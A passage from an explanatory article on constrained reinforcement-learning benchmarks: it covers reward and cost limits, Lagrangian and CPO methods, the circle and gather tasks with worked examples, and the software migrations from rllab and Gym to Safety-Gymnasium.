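# Constrained-control benchmarks from the circle and gather tasks to Safety-Gymnasium

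## Rewards, costs and the software beneath a benchmark

Constrained-control benchmarks are simulated robot tasks that score a learning program separately on how well it does the task and how unsafely it behaves. In a typical task, a small robot earns points for reaching a goal on a floor dotted with forbidden circles, and a separate tally counts the moments it spends inside a circle. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, use such tasks to compare algorithms meant for places where errors do damage. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a factory arm that could break itself or hurt someone while it learns to assemble a product.

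"Constrained Policy Optimization" introduced an algorithm of the same name (CPO) and two kinds of task to test it on, called circle and gather. Larger collections of tasks with shared code, called suites, followed: Safety Gym in 2019, safe-control-gym in 2021, Bullet-Safety-Gym in 2022 and Safety-Gymnasium in 2023. The robots, rules and underlying software changed from one suite to the next, and so did the measured ranking of algorithms. To follow those changes, a reader needs to know what the reward and cost scores measure and which programs produce them.

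### Reward, cost and the limit

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is the simulated world it acts in. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as sensor readings, and chooses an action, such as how hard to drive each wheel. The environment then returns a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π. In this field the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters.

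An episode is a run of steps from a fresh start to an end. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes termination, where the robot reaches a state that ends the task, such as succeeding or falling over, from truncation, where time runs out.

Cost is a number, separate from reward, that records unsafe behaviour at a time step. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) presented Safety Gym, where the default cost is 1 if something unsafe happened at that step and 0 if not. An episode cost of 40 therefore means 40 unsafe steps, whether the robot sat in one forbidden circle for all 40 or clipped 40 circles for one step each.

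The formal model that joins the two numbers is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and a rule for how each action changes the state. The constrained version adds a cost function and a cost limit d, and the problem becomes:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the expected sum of rewards under policy π, and J_C(π) is the expected sum of costs. A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own limit, but Ray and colleagues combine all unsafe events into one cost. The limit applies to the average over episodes, so a policy that incurs no cost in half its episodes and a cost of 50 in the other half satisfies a limit of 25. Stricter constraints exist, such as a cap on the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some threshold, but Ray and colleagues use the average in their experiments.

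### Two ways of adding up costs

"Sum of costs" can mean two things. An undiscounted sum adds the costs as they stand. A discounted sum first multiplies the cost at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1, so that later costs count for less. Theorists like discounting because it keeps the sum finite even if the episode never ends. Take two episodes of three steps each, with γ = 0.9:

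| | Cost at step 0 | Cost at step 1 | Cost at step 2 | Undiscounted sum | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early harm | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 |
| Late harm | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 |

If the limit is 1.8, both episodes exceed it under the undiscounted sum, but the second passes under the discounted sum only because its harm came later.

Over long episodes, discounted and undiscounted sums of cost can differ greatly. Achiam and colleagues define J_C as a discounted sum and set γ to 0.995. Ray and colleagues use undiscounted sums, with episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, so the limits in the two papers are not on the same scale. With γ = 0.995, an unsafe final step in a Safety Gym episode would count for less than 0.01, and 25 unsafe steps spread evenly over the episode would add up to only about 5. A limit of 25 on the discounted sum would allow roughly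 126 evenly spread unsafe steps.

A paper's formal definition also does not always show whether its reported costs are discounted. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) define the constraint as a discounted sum and train with γ = 0.99, but some of their cost limits are 400. With a cost of at most 1 per step, a discounted sum at that γ cannot exceed 100, so a limit of 400 makes sense only for undiscounted totals.

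### Enforcing the limit

The simplest way to make an ordinary algorithm account for cost is to train it on reward minus ν times cost, for some constant penalty ν. But ν is hard to choose. If every shortcut through a forbidden circle takes one unsafe step and earns 2 extra points of reward, the best policy takes every shortcut at ν = 1.9 and none at ν = 2.1. A designer who could tolerate 25 unsafe steps per episode cannot express that limit through ν. In real tasks shortcuts differ in value and the switch is less abrupt, but the designer still has to train an agent to find out how much cost a given penalty leads to. Doubling all the rewards would also double the penalty needed.

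When Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, a penalty of 1 produced policies with massive costs, and a penalty of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn reward. Spoor and colleagues trained agents with 25 fixed penalties between 0.1 and 10 on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with ten runs for each. They found that the best penalty depended on both the task and the cost limit, even though they had rescaled reward and cost so that a penalty of 1 weighted them equally. Even choosing a penalty from these results did not reliably bring the average cost close to the limit. For a limit of 25, the chosen penalty gave an average cost of 4.75 on one circle task and 28.05 on a box-pushing task. Ray and colleagues also object that a penalty that yields a safe policy at the end of training does not guarantee safe behaviour during training, a problem that better tuning would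 not remove.

A Lagrangian method keeps the penalty but adjusts it during training. The algorithm changes the policy so as to raise J(π) − ν(J_C(π) − d), and at intervals it updates the penalty coefficient, or multiplier, by the rule

ν ← max(0, ν + α(J_C − d))

where α is a learning rate. With d = 25 and α = 0.01, an average episode cost of 45 raises ν by 0.2, and an average of 15 lowers it by 0.1. The max keeps ν from going negative, which would reward the agent for unsafe steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of breaking the constraint. Because the rule sits on top of an existing algorithm, researchers have combined it with several. The two combinations in Safety Gym are PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, after proximal policy optimization and trust region policy optimization, two standard algorithms that on their own ignore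 cost.

At each update, CPO runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimates how small changes to the network would alter reward and cost. It then solves a small optimisation problem to find the change with the highest predicted reward among those that keep the predicted cost at or below the limit d and the new policy within a set distance of the old one (the trust region). The solution also gives a new penalty coefficient, so CPO does not carry a multiplier over from one update to the next. If no change within the trust region meets the limit, CPO ignores reward and takes a step chosen only to reduce cost. Finally, it checks the proposed step and shortens it until the estimates satisfy the constraint.

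The characteristic weakness of the Lagrangian method is that its multiplier lags behind the cost, because it is in effect a running total of past violations. The multiplier keeps rising while cost exceeds the limit and peaks only when cost has come back down to it. By then the penalty is too heavy, and cost keeps falling. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, showed that cost and multiplier can oscillate in this way throughout training. They damped the oscillation by making the multiplier also depend on the current size of the violation and its rate of change. The problem persists, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller to reduce it. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used library of these algorithms, warns that a large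 starting multiplier or learning rate can depress reward and that a small one can let violations through.

CPO's weakness is that it relies on approximations. Achiam and colleagues prove that after an exact update the expected cost exceeds the limit d by at most √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)², where δ is the size of the trust region and ε measures how far the new policy's choices can shift expected cost from any single state. With their settings, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the factor multiplying ε is about 5,600. Even an ε of 0.1 would allow an overshoot of about 560, although the discounted sum can never exceed 200 when each step costs 0 or 1. The bound is therefore very loose at these settings, and the practical algorithm solves the update only approximately. How well CPO keeps to a limit has to be tested by experiment, and Achiam and colleagues' favourable results did not carry over to Safety Gym.

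### Four layers of software

A benchmark task looks like a set of rules, but what researchers actually run is a stack of programs, which different people often maintain.

| Layer | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physics engine | Computes how simulated bodies move and collide | MuJoCo, PyBullet |
| Binding | Lets a program in one language call a library in another | mujoco-py, MuJoCo's own Python package |
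| Agent–environment interface | Fixes the calls through which agent and environment exchange actions, observations and rewards | Gym, Gymnasium |
| Task code | Places the robot and obstacles, computes reward and cost | Safety Gym |

At each step, the learning algorithm calls a function named `step`, which the interface defines, with an action. The task code passes the action through the binding to the physics engine, which computes the new positions. The task code then reads those positions, checks whether the robot has touched anything forbidden, and returns the results. *OpenAI Gym* (2016) introduced the interface so that many tasks could share the same calls. The interface has no separate return value for cost. Safety Gym therefore returns four items (observation, reward, a flag for the end of the episode, and a dictionary of extra information) and puts the cost in the dictionary, so an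 algorithm that doesn't read it there trains without taking cost into account.

Hinsen (2017) argues in *Sustainable software and reproducible research* that neglected software stops working because the software beneath it changes while its own code stays the same. He therefore objects to programmers' common claim that such software "rots". A change in any lower layer can break everything above it. An unmaintained middle layer has problems on both sides, because the layers above and below it change while its own code does not.

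OpenAI has deprecated *mujoco-py*, its binding that lets Python programs call the MuJoCo engine. The binding is tied to version 2.1 of the engine, which users must download separately and link to compiled code. The Farama Foundation, the non-profit organisation that maintains Gymnasium, notes that older versions of mujoco-py do not work with version 3 or later of Cython, a tool for compiling Python-like code. A task that depends on such a binding may therefore fail to install on a new computer even if the task's own code has not changed.

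Switching to a maintained binding means rewriting code. According to MuJoCo's *Python Bindings* documentation, the old call `sim.step()` becomes `mujoco.mj_step(model, data)`, and the programmer must create and keep track of the model and its data. Moving from Gym to Gymnasium also breaks code. Gymnasium's `step` function returns five items instead of four because it reports termination and truncation separately, so code that expects four stops with an error. The *Changelog* for MIMo, a project that simulates an infant's body, lists both moves under "The Big Migration" release.

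Errors of this kind are at least easy to notice, but a benchmark can also keep running and produce different results. The Farama Foundation warns that MuJoCo's exact behaviour shifts slightly between versions because the order of floating-point operations changes. By convention, Gymnasium raises the version number in a task's name whenever the task's behaviour changes. Versions 2 and 3 of its MuJoCo robot tasks run on mujoco-py, and versions 4 and 5 run on the official binding. Two scores for the same task are comparable only if the version numbers match, and papers do not always report them.

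Researchers whose benchmark stops working have several options, and each affects old results differently. One is to fork the code, which means making a copy that other people modify and maintain separately. A fork initially behaves identically to the original, but differences appear over time. Gymnasium began as a fork of Gym, and *PyFlyt* (2023) recounts that Gym's volunteer contributors moved to Gymnasium and did all further maintenance there.

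A port is a version of a task rewritten for another physics engine or interface. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes Bullet-Safety-Gym as a variant of Safety Gym on the PyBullet engine, with more robots and tasks. A port can change the scores even if it preserves every reward and cost rule, because two engines may simulate how a wheel grips or a box slides differently.

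A replacement is a suite that takes over the role of an older one, wherever its code comes from. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a suite of the same name that replaces Safety Gym. A replacement can contain both ports of old tasks and new ones, so an old score may not apply even when the task name is familiar.

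## How the circle and gather tasks work

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks in which the quickest way to earn reward is often unsafe. In circle, a robot earns most by running around a large circle, but most of that circle lies outside the safe area. In gather, it earns reward by collecting apples on a floor that also holds bombs, and each bomb it picks up adds to its cost. The researchers trained simulated robots on five combinations of robot and task: Point-Circle, Ant-Circle, Humanoid-Circle, Point-Gather and Ant-Gather.

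### The robots and rllab

The simplest robot is a point-mass that moves around on a flat floor. The ant has four legs, and the humanoid has a head, a body, arms and legs. The sizes of their states and actions give an idea of how much harder the second and third are to control:

| Robot | Numbers in the state | Numbers in the action |
|---|---|---|
| Point-mass | 9 | 2 |
| Ant | 32 | 8 |
| Humanoid | 102 | 10 |

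The state is the list of numbers the policy receives at each step, such as joint angles and speeds. For the ant and the humanoid, each number in the action drives one joint. A point-mass policy only has to learn where to go, while an ant policy also has to learn to walk, and a humanoid policy has to learn to walk on two legs without falling over.

The ant and the humanoid come from rllab, the software in which Achiam and colleagues ran all their experiments. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) introduced rllab in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* as an open-source package of 31 simulated control tasks, with code for the main learning algorithms of the time. They argued that the field's progress was hard to measure because it had no demanding set of shared tasks. The simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, ran on Box2D, a two-dimensional physics engine,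 and the walking robots ran on MuJoCo. The CPO code that Achiam, Held and colleagues released is a module that users add to an rllab installation, and its example command trains an agent on Point-Gather.

None of rllab's tasks had a separate cost. According to rllab's *Implementing New Environments*, a task's `step` function returns the same four items as in Gym. rllab's locomotion tasks were also simpler than the circle task. They rewarded the ant and the humanoid for moving forward as fast as they could, while the circle task has them run in a loop.

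### The circle task

At each step of circle, the task code computes two numbers from the robot's position (x, y) and velocity v:

reward = v·[−y, x] / (1 + | ‖(x, y)‖ − d |)

cost = 1 if |x| > x_lim, and 0 otherwise

The target circle is centred at (0, 0), and ‖(x, y)‖ is the robot's distance from its centre. Here d is the circle's radius, although the same paper also uses d for the cost limit.

The top of the fraction measures how fast the robot is going around the centre. It is the dot product of the robot's velocity and the arrow [−y, x], which is at right angles to the line from the centre to the robot, points counter-clockwise, and is as long as the robot's distance from the centre. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) write this product out as −y·v_x + x·v_y in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*. It equals the distance from the centre times the counter-clockwise part of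 the robot's speed. Doubling the speed therefore doubles the reward, while a robot that runs straight outwards earns nothing and one that runs clockwise earns negative reward.

The denominator is 1 plus the distance to the target circle, so the reward falls quickly as the agent moves inside or outside the circle. For the ant, whose target circle has a radius of 10, running counter-clockwise at speed 1 earns 10 per step on the circle, 4.5 at a radius of 9 and 0.83 at a radius of 5.

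The cost depends only on the robot's x-coordinate. Two parallel lines, at x = x_lim and x = −x_lim, bound a safe strip that passes through the middle of the circle and extends beyond it at the top and bottom. The robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends outside the strip, however far outside it is. The lines are not physical walls, so the robot can cross them without slowing down, and crossing does not end the episode.

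The agent therefore cannot sense the boundary directly and has to infer its location from the agent's own coordinates and the costs it has received. The standard ant and humanoid states in OpenAI Gym leave out the robot's position on the floor, so Zhang and colleagues had to add x and y when they rebuilt the task there.

Achiam and colleagues chose these settings:

| | Point-mass | Ant | Humanoid |
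|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of target circle, d | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Boundary, x_lim | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Steps per episode | 50–65 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Cost limit | 5 | 10 | 10 |

The safe strip is narrow in every case. The ant, for example, has to follow a circle 20 units across, but its strip is 6 units wide.

### A worked example with the ant

To work out how much reward the ant must give up to stay safe, we can assume that it runs counter-clockwise at a constant speed of 1, with length in metres. Because its speed is constant, its average reward per metre of path is also its average reward per step.

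If the agent ignores the cost and follows the target circle, it stays at distance 10 from the centre and its whole velocity points counter-clockwise. The numerator is then 10 and the denominator is 1, so the reward is 10 at every step.

The safe parts of that circle are the two arcs at the top and bottom where |x| is at most 3. Each arc extends arcsin(3/10), or about 17.5°, to either side of its midpoint, so it spans about 35°. The two arcs together span about 70°, or 19.4% of the circle. The ant spends the other 80.6% of each lap outside the boundary.

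To stay safe, the agent can run up the line x = 3, follow the circle's top arc to the left, run down the line x = −3 and return along the bottom arc. The lines meet the circle at y = ±√(10² − 3²) ≈ ±9.54, so each straight section is about 19.08 metres long. Each arc is about 6.09 metres long.

On the arcs the ant still earns 10. On the right-hand line it moves straight up, so its velocity is [0, 1], and the dot product with [−y, x] is simply x, which is 3. The reward at height y is therefore

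3 / (1 + 10 − √(9 + y²))

This is 3/8, or 0.375, halfway up the line, where the ant is 7 metres inside the target circle. It rises to 0.58 at a height of 5, to 1.22 at a height of 8 and to 3 at the corner. Even at the corner the ant earns 3 and not 10, because only three-tenths of its velocity points along the circle. Adding up this reward over the whole line (by integrating the expression from y = −9.54 to y = 9.54) gives 15.01, and the left-hand line gives the same. For a full lap:

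| Part of the lap | Length in metres | Average reward | Length × average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines | 38.16 | 0.79 | 30.02 |
| Two arcs | 12.19 | 10 | 121.88 |
| Whole lap | 50.35 | 3.02 | 151.90 |

Staying safe reduces the ant's reward by about 70%, from 10 to about 3 per step. The ant earns four-fifths of the remaining reward on the arcs, which make up a quarter of the distance, and the rest while travelling between them. The same calculation gives an average of 2.6 per step for both the point-mass, with 89% of its target circle unsafe, and the humanoid, with 84%.

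According to the formula, an ant that could turn sharply without losing speed would earn more per metre on a shorter loop than on the long one along the two lines. A caption in the paper describes the long loop as the optimal path under the constraint. On the shorter loop, the ant would follow the top arc to the left, run down the left-hand line only as far as y = 7, cut straight across to the right-hand line and climb back to the arc. The arc earns 60.94 and the two short stretches of line earn 7.76, but the cut loses 11.11 because it goes the wrong way around the centre. The total is 57.59 over 17.17 metres, or 3.35 per metre, which is 11% more than on the long loop. The simulated ant has to slow down to turn, which may cancel the advantage, but the long loop is still better treated as a good safe route than as the one with the best possible score.

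The limit of 10 on discounted cost allows some unsafe steps. With the paper's discount factor of 0.995, an ant that was outside the boundary for all 500 steps would have a discounted cost of about 184. An ant that followed the target circle would have a cost of roughly 148, almost fifteen times the limit. If unsafe steps are spread evenly over the episode, the limit permits about 27 of them. A policy that makes full use of the limit will use these steps to cut a corner or follow an arc a little too far.

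The example also helps show why a fixed penalty works badly here. With a penalty of ν for each unsafe step, the full circle earns an average of 10 − 0.806ν at speed 1, while the long safe loop still earns 3.02. The safe loop earns more only if ν is above about 8.7. At speed 2 the threshold is about 17, because running faster increases the reward but not the share of steps that are unsafe. At speed 0.1 it is below 1. The right penalty therefore changes as the ant learns to run. This may help explain why a fixed penalty of 5 kept the ant from ever learning to earn reward, because an ant that can barely walk loses far more from a few steps across the line than it could earn there.

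### Where gather came from

Gather began as one of rllab's hardest tasks. Duan and colleagues called it "Locomotion + Food Collection" and listed it among their hierarchical tasks, in which a robot must learn a basic skill and decide what to use it for. In gather, the robot must learn to move and then to steer towards food and away from bombs. The robot was either the ant or the swimmer, a chain of three links that pushes itself through a simulated fluid. Its range sensors detected nearby food and bombs. Each episode lasted up to 500 steps and contained eight pieces of food, worth +1 each, and eight bombs, worth −1 each, so the best possible score was 8.

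Duan and colleagues tried eight algorithms, with an extensive search for good settings and 500 rounds of training, and none came close to learning the task. With the swimmer, every algorithm averaged 0.0. With the ant, one algorithm failed for technical reasons and the other seven averaged between −0.1 and −6.7, while an ant that moved at random averaged −5.8. These averages cover all of training, not just the end, but an algorithm that learned the task early would still have averaged well above zero.

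The main obstacle is the sparse reward. An ant that cannot yet walk will hardly ever touch a piece of food, so it gets almost no information about which movements are useful. The original locomotion tasks don't have this problem because every small movement forward earns some reward.

### Turning bombs into a cost

In rllab's version of the gather task, each piece of food added 1 to the score and each bomb subtracted 1. A robot that collected eight pieces of food and four bombs scored 4, the same as one that collected four pieces of food and no bombs. If the bombs stand for accidents, a robot with four accidents got the same score as a robot with none.

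Achiam and colleagues scored the food, which they called apples, separately from the bombs. Each apple adds 10 to the reward, and each bomb adds 1 to the cost without changing the reward. The first robot now has a reward of 80 and a cost of 4, and the second has a reward of 40 and a cost of 0. A policy that regularly behaved like the first robot would exceed a limit of 0.2 bombs per episode, however many apples it collected.

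The settings for the two versions of gather differ a good deal:

| | Point-Gather | Ant-Gather |
|---|---|---|
| Apples | 2 | 8 |
| Bombs | 8 | 8 |
| Reward per apple | +10 | +10 |
| Cost per bomb | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for falling over | – | −10 |
| Steps per episode | 15 | 500 |
| Cost limit | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Ant-Gather keeps the robot, the numbers of objects and the episode length of the rllab task. Point-Gather is a much smaller problem, because the robot does not have to learn to walk and can earn a reward of at most 20. *IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) tests another algorithm on Point-Gather and describes the floor as a fixed square with the apples and bombs in random places. A policy therefore has to react to the objects around it rather than memorise a route.

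An ant that falls over loses 10, the value of one apple, and its episode ends. This penalty may well have been in rllab's code already. The published description of food collection does not mention it, but the average of −5.8 for an ant acting at random is hard to explain without it, because the ant would have to run into about six more bombs than pieces of food per episode.

The penalty for falling means that the task treats two kinds of harm differently. Hitting a bomb counts towards a limit, but falling, which could easily damage a real robot, only reduces the reward, so enough apples can make up for it. Falling also ends the episode, which prevents the robot from hitting more bombs. A policy that fell over immediately in every episode would earn −10 each time and still satisfy the constraint.

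### Fractions of a bomb

The limit of 0.1 bombs in Point-Gather is an average, so it allows the robot to hit about one bomb in every ten episodes. Discounting makes little difference because an episode has only fifteen steps, and a bomb hit on the last step still counts as 0.93.

Episodes last only 15 steps, so the point-mass has little time to explore, and a detour around a bomb may keep it from reaching an apple. With unlimited time, it could go around every bomb and still reach both apples, unless bombs blocked the way completely. The short episode therefore creates much of the conflict between reward and cost, and a longer one would make the same cost limit easier to meet without losing apples.

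Ant-Gather lasts more than thirty times as long, yet its limit is only twice as high. Discounting matters a great deal over an episode this long. A bomb halfway through counts for 0.29 and one at the very end for 0.08. If the limit applies to the discounted sum, as in the paper's definition, and bombs are spread evenly over the 500 steps, the limit of 0.2 allows a little more than one bomb every two episodes. Without discounting, it would allow one every five episodes.

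Limits this low are also hard to check. Each Point-Gather update used 50,000 steps, or about 3,300 episodes of 15 steps. A policy that hits 0.1 bombs per episode will hit about 330 in total, and that number will typically vary by about 18, or 5%, by chance. Each Ant-Gather update used 100,000 steps, or only 200 full episodes. A policy that hits 0.2 bombs per episode will hit about 40, give or take 6, or 16%. (These estimates count bombs without discounting and assume that hits are independent of one another.) A policy slightly over the limit can therefore easily appear to be slightly under it.

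Ant-Circle has batches of the same size but gives the algorithm far more data on violations. A policy at the limit spends about 27 steps per episode outside the boundary, or more than 5,000 per batch. These steps come in runs, so they carry less information than 5,000 separate violations would, but they show clearly where the policy goes wrong.

### Two kinds of conflict

The circle task tests whether an algorithm can hold a policy at a boundary that the reward constantly pushes it across. The reward is dense, so almost any movement around the centre raises or lowers it, and the algorithm soon learns which direction raises it. The path with the highest reward is mostly unsafe, so even a skilled robot cannot avoid the conflict between reward and safety. As the robot gets better at running, it can gain more reward by crossing the boundary. A good algorithm should settle close to the limit without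 swinging above and below it.

In gather, a skilled ant with 500 steps could often collect all eight apples and avoid every bomb, so better perception and steering can raise the reward and lower the cost together. The task tests whether an algorithm can learn from rare events. An episode of Ant-Gather contains at most eight apples and eight bombs, and most steps bring neither reward nor cost. Once a policy is fairly safe, it hits bombs even less often, which gives the algorithm less evidence for learning to avoid them.

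The same average cost can therefore have different causes in the two tasks. If an algorithm exceeds the cost limit in circle, it has probably given unsafe steps the wrong weight. In gather, it may weight them correctly and still hit bombs because the policy steers badly or because the batch gave a poor estimate of the cost.

In both tasks, a robot can avoid any cost by standing still, either in the middle of the circle or wherever it is on the gather floor, but it then earns no reward. A low cost therefore means little unless the reward is reported with it. In the worked example for circle, an ant running at speed 1 around a smaller circle of radius 3 would be completely safe but would earn only 0.375 per step. A policy that has learned to shuttle between the arcs earns about eight times as much.

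### What the tasks leave out

Neither task contains a hazard that physically obstructs the robot. Circle has nothing to bump into, and in gather the robot collects bombs, which don't block its way or knock it over. In a real workshop, a collision is unsafe and also changes what happens next, because the robot bounces back, gets stuck or pushes something over. Crossing the boundary in circle has no such physical effect, so a policy can treat it only as something that counts toward the constraint. Safety-Gymnasium later made the boundaries visible as walls, but a robot can still pass through them and only incurs a cost.

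Circle also uses the same radius and the same two lines in every episode. The policy receives the robot's coordinates, so it can memorise a single route, and a good score is not evidence that the agent could recognise a boundary in a new place. Gather varies its layout between episodes, but only by changing where the same two kinds of object sit on an open floor. During an episode, only the robot moves, and all bombs are equally bad.

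Each task has just one constraint and no graded difficulty levels. The difficulty changes mainly with the choice of robot, which makes failures hard to interpret. If an algorithm does well with the point-mass and badly with the ant, the cause could be the constraint or the difficulty of learning to walk. In the doctoral thesis *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) repeats both tasks with the same formulas and settings, but adds that a proper comparison of the algorithms required a better benchmark. Researchers nevertheless kept using the tasks after rllab fell out of use, partly because the rules are short enough to reimplement from a written description. For example, Gronauer (2022) included versions of both in Bullet-Safety-Gym.

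## The 2017 experiments and the reuse of their tasks

Achiam and colleagues designed circle and gather to test whether CPO could keep cost near its limit throughout training. They ran training five times on each of the two point-mass tasks and ten times on each of the other three. The policies were small neural networks, with about 2,800 parameters for the point-mass and 9,000 for the humanoid.

The researchers mainly compared CPO with primal-dual optimisation (PDO), a Lagrangian method. PDO used the same trust region as CPO and shortened its steps in a similar way, so the main difference was that PDO carried its penalty coefficient over from one update to the next. They also tested plain TRPO, which ignores cost, and TRPO with a fixed penalty of 1, 5 or 50.

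### Costs near the limit

CPO brought the cost close to the limit in all five combinations, and almost exactly to the limit in the two point-mass tasks. TRPO's policies broke the constraint, which confirms that the limits forced a trade-off between reward and safety. PDO usually met the limit by the end of training, but before then its cost often rose above the limit or fell well below it.

The clearest example is Ant-Circle. For about the first 350 updates the ant could not run, so it stayed roughly within the limit and there was little excess cost to push PDO's coefficient up. Then the ant learned to run, and the cost spiked before the coefficient had risen enough to restrain it. The worked example for circle gives a rough estimate of the delay. An ant that follows the whole target circle exceeds the limit by about 138, so PDO, with its learning rate of 0.01, raises the coefficient by about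 1.4 per update. At speed 1 the coefficient has to reach about 8.7 before the safe route scores higher, which takes six or seven updates, or well over a thousand episodes of mostly unsafe running.

One possible remedy is to start with a high coefficient and let it fall. Achiam and colleagues tried a starting value of 1,000 in the point-mass tasks, and PDO then kept to the limit but earned much less reward. That starting value was extreme, however. In Point-Circle, where the limit is 5, even a policy with zero cost lowers the coefficient by only 0.05 per update, so the coefficient would take 20,000 updates to reach zero. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a moderately high starting value would perform.

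CPO needed some tuning too. With the ant and the humanoid, it initially overestimated how strongly its policy affected the cost, so it took unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues fixed this by giving less weight to costs further in the future when estimating the effect of each action. They chose the weighting after trying three values, and used the same settings for every algorithm.

### A learned safety margin

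In every task except Point-Gather, the cost that CPO held near the limit was not the cost in the task's rules. Achiam and colleagues expected CPO's approximations to cause some violations, so they added a safety margin, which they called cost shaping:

shaped cost = cost + α × (predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within the next T steps)

The prediction came from a second, smaller neural network, which the researchers retrained at every update. It predicted 5 steps ahead in Point-Circle and 20 steps ahead with the ant and the humanoid. Point-Gather had no shaping because its episodes last only 15 steps.

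Shaping adds cost before the robot reaches the boundary. If the ant leaves the safe strip for 20 steps, the true cost is 20, ignoring discounting. If the network predicts this perfectly, the shaped cost is at least 40, because the network also outputs a probability of 1 on each of the 20 steps before the ant crosses the line.

The weight α was 1 in the circle tasks but 0.01 in Ant-Gather, probably because bombs are so rare. The limit was 0.2, and with a weight of 1, a perfect prediction would add about 20 to the shaped cost for every bomb, compared with about 0.2 at a weight of 0.01.

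The main learning curves plot the shaped cost, except for Point-Gather. The shaped cost is never lower than the true cost, so a policy whose shaped cost is at the limit has a true cost within the limit, but the curves do not show by how much. PDO's spike in Ant-Circle may include some predicted danger as well as steps outside the strip. A separate experiment compared the true cost with and without shaping. CPO nearly met the limit without shaping, and shaping removed almost all of the remaining error.

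Shaping also affects how to interpret the fixed-penalty results, in which a penalty of 1 was too low for the ant and 5 was too high. The penalty multiplied the shaped cost, so a penalty of 5 could subtract up to 10 from the reward for one unsafe step and could also reduce the reward for safe steps near the line.

### The same tasks with new settings

Achiam and colleagues published learning curves but no table of final scores, so later researchers had to rerun CPO to compare it with their own algorithms. Most also changed the tasks.

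Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, tested algorithms that replace the limit on an episode's total cost with a condition the policy must meet in every state. They raised the limit in Point-Circle from 5 to 7. In Point-Gather, they made each bomb reduce the reward by 10 as well as adding 1 to the cost, and they raised the limit from 0.1 to 2 for algorithms built on PPO and to 4 for those built on DDPG, another standard algorithm. In Ant-Gather, the corresponding limits were 5 and 10, but an episode contains only eight bombs, so no policy could exceed the limit of 10. They also changed CPO by building it on PPO and leaving out the check that shortens unsafe steps.

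Even a limit of 2 in Point-Gather looks very loose given the results of Liu and colleagues, whose untrained policy hit about 0.8 bombs per episode. In their experiments, CPO with a limit of 1 earned almost as much reward as TRPO. Yet Chow and colleagues report that agents that ignored cost broke the constraints in their tasks. The two versions of Point-Gather probably differed in some way not covered by the published settings, such as the size of the floor.

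Liu and colleagues tested IPO, an algorithm whose penalty grows without bound as the cost approaches the limit. When they set the limit to 1, CPO's cost rose to about 1, while IPO's fell to about 0.25. They count this against CPO, but a CMDP gives no credit for staying further below the limit, so both policies were acceptable. If a designer would prefer 0.25 bombs to 1, the limit should have been lower.

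For their main comparison, Liu and colleagues kept the 2017 limits of 0.1 for Point-Gather and 5 for Point-Circle. They also tried limits on the average cost per step. Their limit of 0.2 in Point-Circle allows 10 to 13 unsafe steps in an episode of the original length, about twice as many as the 2017 limit allows. In another experiment, they added mines to Point-Gather as a second hazard with its own limit.

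Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, stayed closer to the 2017 experiments. They used the point-mass and the ant in rllab, with the same limits and almost the same episode lengths. They also added two traffic tasks. In one, the policy controls traffic lights, which must not stay red for more than seven seconds in a row. In the other, it controls self-driving cars at a bottleneck and must not slow human drivers down for more than ten seconds.

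Yang and colleagues' algorithm, PCPO, first takes the step that most improves reward, then moves to the nearest policy that meets the limit. This is simpler than CPO's update, but as *CSPO* (2026) points out, it enforces the limit only after the reward step. Yang and colleagues report that, for the same gain in reward, PCPO had 66 times less constraint violation than CPO in Point-Circle and 15 times less in Point-Gather.

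For these figures, Yang and colleagues ran CPO differently from Achiam and colleagues. They left out cost shaping and reduced the trust region from 0.01 to 0.0001 for every algorithm. They also compared the undiscounted cost with the limit in their plots. If the algorithms limited the discounted cost, as in the theory behind them, an ant at the limit of 10 in Ant-Circle would appear at about 27. Zhang, Vuong and Ross, who developed another rival to CPO, concluded that PCPO did not consistently outperform CPO.

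### From safe areas to speed limits

Chow and colleagues also added a task that constrains the robot's speed rather than its position. In HalfCheetah-Safe, a two-legged robot earns reward for running fast, but each step at a speed above 1 incurs a cost of 1. An episode lasts 200 steps and the limit on total cost is 50, so without discounting the robot may exceed that speed for up to a quarter of the episode. As in circle, the reward constantly encourages behavior that incurs cost. Liu and colleagues used the same task with the same limit.

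Zhang, Vuong and Ross then built speed-limit tasks for six of Gym's standard robots, including the ant, the half-cheetah and the humanoid. They made the cost equal to the speed itself:

cost = |v_x| for robots that move along a line

cost = √(v_x² + v_y²) for robots that move on a plane

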